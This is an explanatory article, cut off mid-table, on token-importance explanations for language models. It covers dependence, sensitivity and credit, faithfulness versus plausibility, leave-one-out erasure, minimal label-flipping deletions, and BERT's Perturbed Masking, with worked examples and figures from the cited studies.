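# Token importance explanations for language models: finding which input words drive a prediction

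## What a token-importance explanation is meant to show

A token-importance explanation lists or ranks the words in an input that most influenced a language model's output. It is one kind of feature attribution, which *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes as measuring how relevant each input feature (a word, phrase or longer span) is to a prediction. These explanations are local, meaning that they concern one output for one input and do not show how the model behaves on other inputs.

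Suppose a model classifies the film comment "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, and we want to know which words drove that label. Most readers would pick "boring", and Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), who use this example in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine the model picking it too. But readers base their guess on their knowledge of English, and the model might have learned that "but" appears mostly in bad reviews, or that "ok" is faint praise. The guess has to be checked against the model, which first requires deciding what "drove" means.

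### What the model computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. When a word spans several tokens, anyone scoring words has to treat the pieces together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, for example, hid all the pieces of a split word at once. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and many layers of arithmetic then mix the vectors and produce a score for every possible output. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

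p(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the score of output c, and the sum runs over all the outputs k. If "negative" scores 2 and "positive" scores 0, the model gives "negative" a probability of about 0.88.

A classifier stops there, with one small set of probabilities per input. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, associate this sort of comprehension task with encoder-only models such as BERT, which read the whole input in both directions. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 write text one token at a time, each conditional on the tokens before it. A generated answer therefore has a probability at every step, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

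P(answer | input) = p(y₁ | input) × p(y₂ | input, y₁) × p(y₃ | input, y₁, y₂) × …

If the model replies with the single word "Negative", explaining its reply is much like explaining a classifier's prediction. If it replies with a paragraph, it is less clear what needs explaining, because "boring" may strongly affect one word of the reply and barely affect the next. The meanings of "drove" are easiest to see when the output is a single label.

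### Three meanings of "drove"

A token-importance explanation is most often meant to show dependence, which is how much the output would change if a token were absent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) interprets the question "What in my input mattered?" this way. The dependence on word i is S(x) − S(x without i), where S is the score or probability of the label.

Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when the word's vector shifts very slightly, as measured by the size of the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ. The word stays in the sentence.

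The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. A word's credit is its share of the total effect. Under a rule called completeness, the shares must add up to the difference between the prediction for the actual input and the prediction for a baseline input, such as a blank one.

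An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A toy scorer rates how negative each word is in the comment "Dull, boring, slow, quiet", giving 1 to "dull", "boring" and "slow" and 0.1 to "quiet". It adds the numbers for "dull" and "boring", caps that sum at 1 and multiplies it by 3. It then adds the number for "slow" and five times the number for "quiet", for a total of 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. An absent word counts as 0, and words with the same role in the calculation split their credit equally.

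| Word | Dependence (drop if the word goes) | Sensitivity (slope) | Credit (share of 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| boring | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| slow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| quiet | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

A different word ranks first in each column, though the table contains no errors. "Dull" and "boring" duplicate each other, so deleting either one alone changes nothing, although together they supply two thirds of the score. "Quiet" contributes little, but the score is highly sensitive to small changes in it.

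The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed derivatives for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In their simplest network, the high values all fell on the second clause. Yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative, and it confidently labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive when given that clause alone. The negative label therefore depended on "I hate the movie", where the sensitivity was low. Li and colleagues had introduced the derivative to measure how much a word contributes to the decision, and they took this case as a limitation of it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on an individual prediction.

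*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks used in geoscience, draws the same distinction between sensitivity and credit with a simple function. Let Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂), and take the point where both inputs are 0, so that Y = 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output comes from the X₂ term. The units also differ, since sensitivity is output per unit of input and credit is simply output. Taking the example further than the study does illustrates that credit always depends on what the inputs are compared with. If "absent" means "set to zero", both inputs are already absent and neither receives any credit.

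*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence by whether removing a piece of information changes the answer. It distinguishes this from internal reliance, because information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence, as with "dull" and "boring". Another test keeps a factor and removes the rest. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both kinds of test on eight commercial models. They called a factor necessary to the extent that changing it changed the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it while removing the other changeable information preserved the output. When the models matched clients with financial advisors, the rankings of factors by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

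Importance rankings can therefore conflict. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film comment in which the word "eastwood" ranks highest by one common method, lowest by two others and somewhere in the middle by a fourth, all for the same BERT model. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods compute different quantities. That seems right in the abstract, but it is less helpful to someone who already knows what they want to find out, since they usually need only one of the three meanings. Rankings can also conflict because the methods are biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that some methods systematically favour certain words or positions in the input, and that the bias varied with the method and the model.

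### Faithfulness and plausibility

Even once its meaning is fixed, an explanation can look excellent and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Earlier work often conflated the two. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same distinction to explanations that language models write about themselves, and call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning. A list of words contains too little to convey a whole reasoning process, but we can ask whether the output depended on those words.

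An explanation can convince readers without being faithful to the model. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a pattern such as "3 out of 10". If a review complains of wooden acting and an endless third act and then ends with that rating, an explanation that highlights "wooden" and "endless" will satisfy nearly everyone but misdescribe the model. Highlighting "3 out of 10" seems less convincing, but it is the faithful explanation that a developer needs to see.

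Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that a helpful explanation need not be faithful, and give an invented system as an example. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would get better at telling good answers from bad ones, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decided. The argument looks sound, and it undercuts any study that offers user performance as proof of faithfulness.

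A plausible explanation can be useful even when it is not faithful. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a student who asks for the value of 5! is better off with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than with a true account of how a network arrived at 120. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so any method will misdescribe the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task than to collect counterexamples.

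### Who wants these explanations

Developers want token-importance explanations for finding shortcuts, which are rules a model learned from its training data that fail when the data change slightly. The film ratings are one example. Bastings and colleagues list others, including toxicity classifiers that rely too heavily on words for identity groups, which is both a shortcut and a bias. A suspicious pattern in the training data doesn't prove that the model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026) first searches the data for candidate shortcuts, then removes each surface pattern while preserving the meaning and checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

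Token importance explanations can also help debug a single wrong answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), masking an average of about two top-ranked input tokens was enough to move a language model away from its erroneous token. Someone rewriting a prompt could start with the top-ranked tokens.

Explanations are also meant for people who are accountable for a decision or affected by it. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY describe operators who use the factors a model lists to monitor the system, diagnose errors or decide when to escalate a case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

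Most of these people are asking about dependence. An auditor who wants to know whether a client's age changed a recommendation is asking what the model would have recommended for a different age. Credit is more useful to a developer who suspects that several words give the model the same information, since removing them one at a time would make each look unimportant. Few people seem likely to want sensitivity for its own sake, because no English word is a tiny step away from "boring". People use gradients mostly because any software that trains networks already computes them.

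### Measuring and asking

Researchers can use an outside procedure to compute importance scores from the model's behaviour or internals, or they can ask the model to list the words that mattered. Which scores they can compute depends on how much access they have to the model.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | Gradients and attention weights, and everything in the rows below |
| Output probabilities | The change in a label's probability when a word goes |
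| Text only | Whether the answer changes, and how often over repeated runs; a named list |

The erasure method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) needs the probability of the correct label before and after a word is deleted. Someone who sees only the model's text output gets a much coarser measure. If deleting "visually" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.60, they see no change because the label is still "negative". Submitting the same input several times recovers some of the detail when the model's answers vary between runs. Pawar and colleagues submitted each altered input three times and scored each factor by the fraction of valid replies that differed from the original, so with three valid replies the score could only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

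Asking a model to list the words that mattered requires only text access, which explains much of the method's appeal now that many of the most widely used models are closed. Agarwal and colleagues consider gradient-based checks nearly impossible for such models because they are so large and their owners keep the weights private. But users don't have to rely on the model's own list, since they can also delete a word and query the model again through the same interface.

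The sources cited for explanations that a model gives when asked are also slightly misleading. When Agarwal and colleagues introduce token importance as a form of self-explanation, they cite the 2015 paper on derivatives by Li and colleagues and the masking paper by Wu and colleagues, both of which describe measurements. Li and colleagues differentiate a class score with respect to the word vectors, and Wu and colleagues hide one word and record how BERT's prediction of another word changes. Neither group asked a model to explain itself, and BERT could hardly have done so, since it fills in hidden words and does not hold conversations. Any support these papers give to derivatives and masking therefore does not carry over to a list that a model writes about itself.

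## Deleting one word and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out whether an output depended on a word is to delete the word and run the model again. Researchers call this leave-one-out, or sometimes occlusion or erasure. The following example applies it to the comment "The movie was boring but visually ok".

1. Run the model on the whole comment and record the probability of its label. Suppose "negative" gets 0.88.
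2. Delete one word, including all of its tokens, and leave the other words as they are.
3. Run the model on the shortened comment and record the probability of the same label, even if another label now ranks first.
4. Subtract the new probability from the old one to get the word's importance score.
5. Put the word back, delete the next one, and carry on to the end. Then rank the words by score.

If deleting "boring" lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.30, "boring" scores 0.58. If deleting "ok" raises it to 0.95, "ok" scores −0.07, because its presence made the label less likely. The sign is easy to get backwards, since a fall in probability gives a positive score. Scoring seven words takes eight runs of the model, one on the full input and one for each deletion. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) measure dependence this way in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, using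 the probability of the predicted label.

The idea predates neural language models. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes two methods from 2008 that alter one input feature at a time and measure how much the prediction changes on average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that most models need a value for every feature, which rules out simply omitting one. Text models can run with a word deleted because they accept inputs of varying length, although the shortened sentence may be ungrammatical.

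### When the output is a written answer

For a generated answer, the steps stay the same but the quantity to record changes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep the model's original response fixed and compare the probability the model assigns to it with and without a passage of the input:

score = log P(response | full context) − log P(response | context without the passage)

The model doesn't write a new response after the deletion. It only assigns probabilities to the old one.

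Liu and colleagues delete sentences or paragraphs, and each deletion requires running a large model over a long text again. They reduce this computation in three ways. First, they store and reuse the model's results for the text before the deleted passage, which don't change because the model processes text from left to right. This saves about half of the arithmetic. Second, they start by deleting whole paragraphs, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Third, they compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster.

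Using a smaller model is slightly odd because the scores describe a model that didn't write the answer. It worked well on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied Wikipedia passages, where scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Using the smaller model seems riskier when looking for a shortcut that only the larger one may have learned.

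Single words can matter in generated text too, even words that look like filler. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) gives an example from partway through a model's written reasoning, where the most likely next word is "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting "and" from the preceding text lowers "complete" to 8.5% and makes "significant" the most likely next word, at 12.1%. The two candidates were already close, so the change in ranking is due as much to the narrow margin as to "and".

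Jiang and colleagues score a word's effect on a whole response by averaging the log probability over the response's tokens and taking the absolute value of the change when the word is deleted. A deletion that makes the response more likely therefore counts the same as one that makes it less likely by the same amount. This is reasonable for finding influence of any kind, but it discards the sign of the change, which can be very useful for finding a model's mistakes.

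### The erasure score of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky

In their erasure paper of December 2016, which Wallace and colleagues cite for leave-one-out, Li and colleagues measured changes in the loss on the correct label. They preferred erasure to the derivatives of the 2015 paper, which they thought relied too heavily on treating the decision score as a linear combination of the inputs. The loss is S = −log P(correct label). It is 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The printed formula for a word's importance is

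I(w) = average over examples of (S − S without w) / S

This has the opposite sign to the results in the paper. When erasing a word hurts the model, the loss goes up, so the printed formula would give important words negative scores. It also can't produce a score above 1, because a loss is never negative, yet Li and colleagues report a score of 104 for "masterpiece". Dropping the minus sign from the definition of S wouldn't help, as it cancels in the fraction. The reported numbers fit the reversed formula:

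I(w) = average over examples of (S without w − S) / S

A positive score now means that erasing the word makes the prediction worse. Scores can't go below −1 and have no upper limit. This is also consistent with the paper, where the lowest printed score is −0.93.

Dividing the increase in loss by the original loss can give a small drop in probability almost the same score as a large one, if the model was more confident to begin with. Suppose erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.30. The loss rises from 0.105 to 1.204, and dividing the increase by the original loss gives a score of 10.4. If erasing a word instead lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises only from 0.010 to 0.105, but the score is still 9.5 because the original loss was so small.

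| Measure | 0.90 to 0.30 | 0.99 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Difference in log probability | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| Relative change in loss | 10.4 | 9.5 |

The first word decided the label and the second hardly mattered, but their relative scores are nearly equal. The plain difference in probability seems much better for explaining a single prediction.

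Averaging over examples can make the inflation worse. Suppose a word appears in ten sentences and scores 10 in one where the model was very confident and −0.1 in each of the others. Its average is 0.91, so it looks helpful even though it was slightly harmful in nine of the ten sentences.

Li and colleagues first applied the score to the individual numbers in a word's vector, setting one to zero each time. With vectors from GloVe, a standard set, one of the 50 numbers dominated almost every task, from tagging parts of speech to recognising names. When they removed it and retrained the network, a different number became dominant. After they removed both and retrained again, importance spread over the rest, and accuracy on part-of-speech tagging was 0.914, compared with 0.912 at the start. A high score therefore shows what one trained network depends on, which the task itself may not require.

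### What three sentiment networks depended on

For whole words, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences with human labels on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The simplest, a standard recurrent network (RNN), had an accuracy of 0.453 on whole sentences. An LSTM, which adds gates that control how much of the summary to keep, reached 0.501. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, reached 0.526.

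For each word, Li and colleagues averaged the score over all the test examples that contained it.

| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Reassuringly, words that express an opinion scored highest in all three networks. Li and colleagues also conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to such words and the RNN the least, presumably because of the gates. This mostly holds in the table, with exceptions for "hated" and "love". But the same fall in probability produces a higher relative score when the model is more confident. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65 scores 7.4, while one from 0.60 to 0.30 scores only 1.4. If the more accurate networks were also more confident, that explains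 some of the gap between 104 and 3.3, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

### Words that score below zero

The negative scores, where erasing a word improved the prediction, may be the most useful part of the experiment. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90 in the bidirectional LSTM, meaning that erasing it reduced the loss by 90 per cent. A reduction of that size would, for example, raise the probability of the correct negative label from 0.10 to 0.79. The review is unfavourable overall but praises one performance, and the network gave that praise too much weight.

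Other negative scores came from different mistakes. "Enjoying" scored −0.81 in a sentence where the reviewer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this", which implies that the reviewer wasn't. "Best" scored −0.80 in an ironic remark that the best way to have any chance of enjoying a film was to lower one's expectations. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where it is part of the praise. "Shame" scored −0.84 in a favourable review because it described what the film evokes in people, not the film's quality.

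A developer could use such a list to decide what sort of training examples to add. But some negative scores don't fit these patterns. All three networks gave "captivating" a strongly negative score in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", even though the word is praise and the sentence has a positive label. This is probably because the labels use a five-point scale. If a network leans towards "very positive", deleting the strongest word helps it predict the correct label, "positive".

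Finding errors this way requires knowing the correct label. To explain a prediction, one would normally measure the change in the predicted label's probability, as Wallace and colleagues do, and this can reverse the sign of a word's importance. If a model wrongly labels the ironic sentence positive, deleting "best" makes the correct label more likely and the predicted label less likely, so "best" has negative importance for the correct label and positive importance for the predicted one.

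Wallace and colleagues are less inclined to trust negative scores. In the phrase "talented and terribly charismatic", leave-one-out gave "terribly" a negative score for a positive prediction. To test whether this was an isolated case, they took positive reviews containing "great", changed it to "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting examples by score, and "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68, where 1 is the most negative.

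They blame the use of the model's confidence, because neural networks can be very confident about meaningless text. They propose using conformity instead, which is the share of the most similar training examples that belong to the predicted class. This change moved the average rank of "terribly" to 7.9 and reduced the number of highlighted words per sentence from 5.79 to 3.65.

These results show that the explanations became more plausible, but they are weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful. If deleting "terribly" raises the model's confidence, a negative score for the word is accurate, even though the model handles the word badly. Conformity also changes what is being explained, because the nearest training examples now determine the prediction instead of the network's usual final step. Accuracy was almost the same (86.6 per cent against 86.7 on film reviews), but two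 equally accurate classifiers can depend on different words.

### The smallest set of words that flips the label

A reader may care less about each word's score than about what it would take to change the answer. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the model's label:

minimise |D| subject to label(text without D) ≠ label(text)

Trying every set is hopeless for ordinary documents. A review of 120 words contains about 191 million different sets of five words.

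They used reinforcement learning instead, which trains a system by rewarding choices that turn out well. A second network, the policy, chooses whether to keep or delete each word in the review, using the sentiment model's internal representation of that word. The sentiment model, which stays fixed, then labels the remaining text. If the label changes, the policy earns a reward of 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of deleted words; otherwise it earns nothing. Changing the label by deleting two words therefore earns 0.5, while deleting ten earns 0.1. Over many attempts, the policy becomes more likely to make the choices that earned more than expected.

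Li and colleagues also subtract a penalty γ each time the policy switches between keeping and deleting within a sentence, which encourages it to delete whole phrases. As a result, the smallest set doesn't always earn the highest reward. With γ at 0.1, deleting two separate words from the middle of a sentence involves four switches and earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while deleting a three-word phrase involves two switches and earns 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13. The phrase will often be easier to read than the two separate words.

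Li and colleagues tested the method on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which average 120 words and carry separate ratings from 1 to 5 for aspects such as service and location. Guests who like a hotel tend to rate everything highly, so for each aspect the researchers chose the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from their other ratings. They then compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, a model that uses attention to pick out relevant words and sentences.

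In the sample reviews that Li and colleagues print, the policy picked out phrases about the aspect in question when it was applied to the memory network. To flip the LSTM's label, it had to delete more words, sometimes including passages about other aspects or the hotel in general. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model. The memory network was also more accurate (39.4 per cent against 29.8 for rooms, for instance), though a much simpler classifier based on word pairs reached 41.1. However, the policy works from the sentiment model's own representations, so the extra deletions for the LSTM could come from a poor search or a poor model, and a few sample reviews aren't enough to show which.

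There is some evidence that reinforcement learning often misses the best set of words. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) compared approximate searches with an exhaustive one on Treebank sentences, which are far shorter than hotel reviews. Reinforcement learning found an optimal set for only 8.83 per cent of the sentences, against 32.67 per cent for the paper's own method. The goal was the smallest set of words that preserves a prediction, so the figures don't carry over directly to flipping one, but in both cases the number of possible sets grows rapidly with the length of the text.

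*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014), published two years before the erasure paper, uses a simpler search. It defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the class, provided that removing only some of them does not. The search begins with ordinary leave-one-out. It then takes the word whose deletion moved the score furthest towards another class, tries deleting each remaining word along with it, and keeps extending the most promising combination until the class changes.

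Martens and Provost prove that, for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, this search finds a smallest possible set of words whose deletion flips the label, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks. They tried the method on classifiers that flag web pages with adult content so that advertisers can avoid them, and the explanations were often about a dozen words long. An extra search for shorter explanations removed a word in fewer than 1 per cent of cases and could take up to two hours per explanation. For finding a label-flipping set today, their original search seems a better starting point than training a policy.

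### Where single deletions fail

Leave-one-out measures how much a prediction depends on one word while the rest of the text stays in place, so it misses words that duplicate each other, as "dull" and "boring" did in the toy scorer. Suppose a review calls a film "boring" in one sentence and "dull" in the next, and a classifier labels it negative. Deleting either word may barely change the prediction because the other remains, so both words would get low importance scores.

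| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Both "boring" and "dull" | 0.95 |
| Either one alone | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting either "boring" or "dull" alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, but deleting both lowers it to 0.30. If deleting "long" lowers the probability to 0.90, "long" scores 0.05 and ranks above the other two words, which score 0.02 each. A different formula doesn't solve this problem, because leave-one-out never deletes the pair. For example, the relative change in loss is 0.4 for each word and 22.5 for the pair, but leave-one-out only measures the 0.4.

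The cause is saturation. Once "boring" has brought the probability to 0.93, "dull" can add at most 0.07, however strongly the model would have responded to it alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with "1 OR 1", which equals 1 and stays 1 if either value is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time gives both zero importance. They call such methods myopic and propose averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, using the Shapley value from game theory.

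Leave-one-out works less well when the input contains more repetition. Wallace and colleagues found that when a review praised a film in four different ways, their conformity version of leave-one-out sometimes gave no word significant importance. The version using ordinary confidence did better because confidence responds to smaller changes. In *TempShap* (2026), which uses time-series data, two equally noisy copies of a signal drove the output, and leave-one-out credited the pair with about half of their joint value. Each copy kept some credit because its noise was different. Perfect copies get no credit, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found when it gave AI agents clones that could do the same work.

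How often repetition makes single deletions misleading depends on the text. Liu and colleagues compared the effect of deleting a whole HotpotQA paragraph with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one by one, and the two correlated at 0.97. Heavy repetition within paragraphs would have lowered that correlation, so single deletions seem fairly safe for that sort of text. The comparison doesn't cover facts repeated across paragraphs, though, and single deletions may be less reliable for film reviews, because reviewers who dislike a film tend to say so more than once.

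Some researchers regard the low scores as correct. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important, and they propose a score for the information that a passage adds to the rest of the context. In their example, three people give directions to a café. The first two give the same advice and the listener follows it. Sengupta and colleagues want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero, which would leave the first person without credit too. An attacker could therefore hide a malicious instruction from such a score by including it twice, which is a problem for security, one of the uses they have in mind.

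A score near zero doesn't show that the model ignored the word. De Cao and colleagues make a similar point with a network trained to judge whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The network has to count both digits, but when the 8s far outnumber the 1s, no single deletion changes the answer. High scores are easier to interpret, because deleting the word did change the output.

If a prediction is confident but every word scores close to zero, deleting one word at a time may have missed words that matter. Deleting words in pairs would then reveal the effect of "boring" and "dull", but a 120-word review has 7,140 pairs, and the test could still fail if the reviewer condemns the film in four different ways.

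## Masking or replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting "boring" from "The movie was boring but visually ok" leaves "The movie was but visually ok", which hardly anyone would write. A model trained on ordinary sentences may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word, and leave-one-out can't separate the two. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the altered text is unlike the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for altered inputs that still resemble that data.

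The damage can also push predictions in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. The same could happen with text. Suppose a classifier labels half of all reviews negative, but 80 per cent once random words are missing. Removing any word then makes a negative prediction more likely, so every word in a negative review scores too low and every word in a positive review scores too high.

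### How far a text can shrink

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can stay confident long after its input has stopped making sense. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, scores the remaining words again and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. They shortened questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and sentences that a model had to compare with another sentence, leaving the paragraph, image or other sentence intact.

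On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words and the sentences to 1.5. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", but the model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On questions about paragraphs, people who saw the shortened versions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full ones.

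Feng and colleagues first removed "Broncos", which had a low importance score, from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question then had no clear answer, because the paragraph says where two teams practised, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. They attribute this to the model and not the importance score, which seems right because the model didn't need the word, so its low score is accurate.

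The model's confidence on the one-word question "did" may mean very little, because it was never trained to give low confidence on one-word questions. It would therefore be strange to conclude that "did" was the reason for the answer. The importance scores were also unstable as words were deleted. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after the next.

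Input reduction makes the problem look worse than it is for leave-one-out, because it deletes many words and searches for deletions that preserve the prediction. Removing one word from a 120-word review changes the text much less. The experiment gives more reason for caution about methods that remove most of a text.

### Perturbed Masking

Some models, such as BERT, were trained on text with masked tokens. BERT's training picked 15 per cent of the tokens in each text for the model to predict. It replaced 80 per cent of these with a special mask token and 10 per cent with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. Masking a word therefore gives BERT an input closer to its training data than deleting the word does.

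Wu and colleagues used this to measure how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of every other word. To find the effect of word j on word i, they

1. replace word i with the mask token, run BERT and record the vector it produces at position i;
2. mask word j as well, run BERT again and record the new vector at position i;
3. calculate the distance between the two vectors.

In symbols, where H(…)ᵢ is BERT's vector at position i and d is the distance:

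f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = d( H(x with i masked)ᵢ , H(x with i and j masked)ᵢ )

Word i has to be masked in both runs. If it were left in the input, BERT would have nothing to predict, and the vector would largely reflect the word itself.

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of d. "Dist" is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. "Prob" converts each vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, then subtracts the original word's probability in the second from its probability in the first. Suppose BERT gives "boring" a probability of 0.04 when only "boring" is masked, and 0.01 when "movie" is masked too. The effect of "movie" on "boring" is 0.03. Prob is negative when masking the second word makes the original word easier to guess. Dist is never negative, but it detects changes that Prob misses, such as a shift from one wrong guess to another.

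Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table called the impact matrix, with a row for each affected word and a column for each word that affects it. The seven-word film comment needs 28 runs of BERT, seven with one word masked and 21 with two, because each two-word run is used to measure the effect in both directions. These two effects can differ. In a sentence ending "this will be a little different", "different" strongly affected the words before it, which matches its grammatical role as the head of that clause.

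When a word is split into pieces, Wu and colleagues mask all the pieces and average the effects on them to get the effect on the whole word. For the effect that the split word has on other words, they use the value for its first piece. They extend the approach to clauses and longer spans by masking every token in a span, averaging the vectors across it and applying Dist.

### What the impact matrix shows

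Wu and colleagues tested whether these effects follow grammar by turning each matrix into a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "the red car", "the" and "red" both attach to "car". They used an existing algorithm to find the tree with the largest total effect among those with no crossing links. They gave every method the correct root, then calculated the percentage of words attached to the right head. They tested on WSJ10-U, which contains newspaper sentences of up to ten words, and PUD, which contains 1,000 sentences with no such limit.

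| Method | WSJ10-U | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Dist | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, Prob | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Right-chain (the next word is always the head) | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Left-chain (the previous word is always the head) | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Untrained BERT, Dist | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The gap between trained and untrained BERT shows that the effects carry information about syntax that BERT learned in training. But the lead over the right-chain rule is modest, and Prob falls slightly behind that rule on PUD. Some of the errors are differences in convention. In "on Sunday", the head is "on" according to the matrix but "Sunday" in the reference trees. When Wu and colleagues ignored the direction of each link, the lead on PUD grew, with scores of 52.1 against 39.9.

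The results were weaker for spans. On scientific abstracts divided into clause-like units, the best trees from BERT scored 34.4. An untrained BERT scored 6.3, but always attaching each unit to the one before it scored 41.5. Wu and colleagues argue that BERT's syntax needn't match a scheme designed by linguists, and they treat their scores as a lower bound on what BERT has learned.

None of this explains why a classifier chose a label, because the output under study is always BERT's prediction of a hidden word. Wu and colleagues also ran a sentiment experiment, in which a separate classifier used trees from BERT to judge which words were close to the item under review. Its accuracy on restaurant reviews was 81.2 per cent, compared with 81.0 using trees from a standard parser. That suggests the trees are useful, but the experiment doesn't measure which words made a review positive. Measuring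 that would require masking each word and recording the change in the label's probability, as in leave-one-out.

Perturbed Masking also doesn't use attention weights. Wu and colleagues compare its impact matrix to attention because both relate pairs of words, but they compute the matrix by changing the input and recording the model's output. Doubts about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour therefore don't apply to this method.

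### Filling the gap in a generative model

Most generative models learn by predicting the next token and have no trained mask token, so anyone who wants to replace a word instead of deleting it has to choose another substitute.

| Choice | What the model receives | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The movie was but visually ok | Text access |
| Neutral marker | The movie was UNKWORDS but visually ok | Text access |
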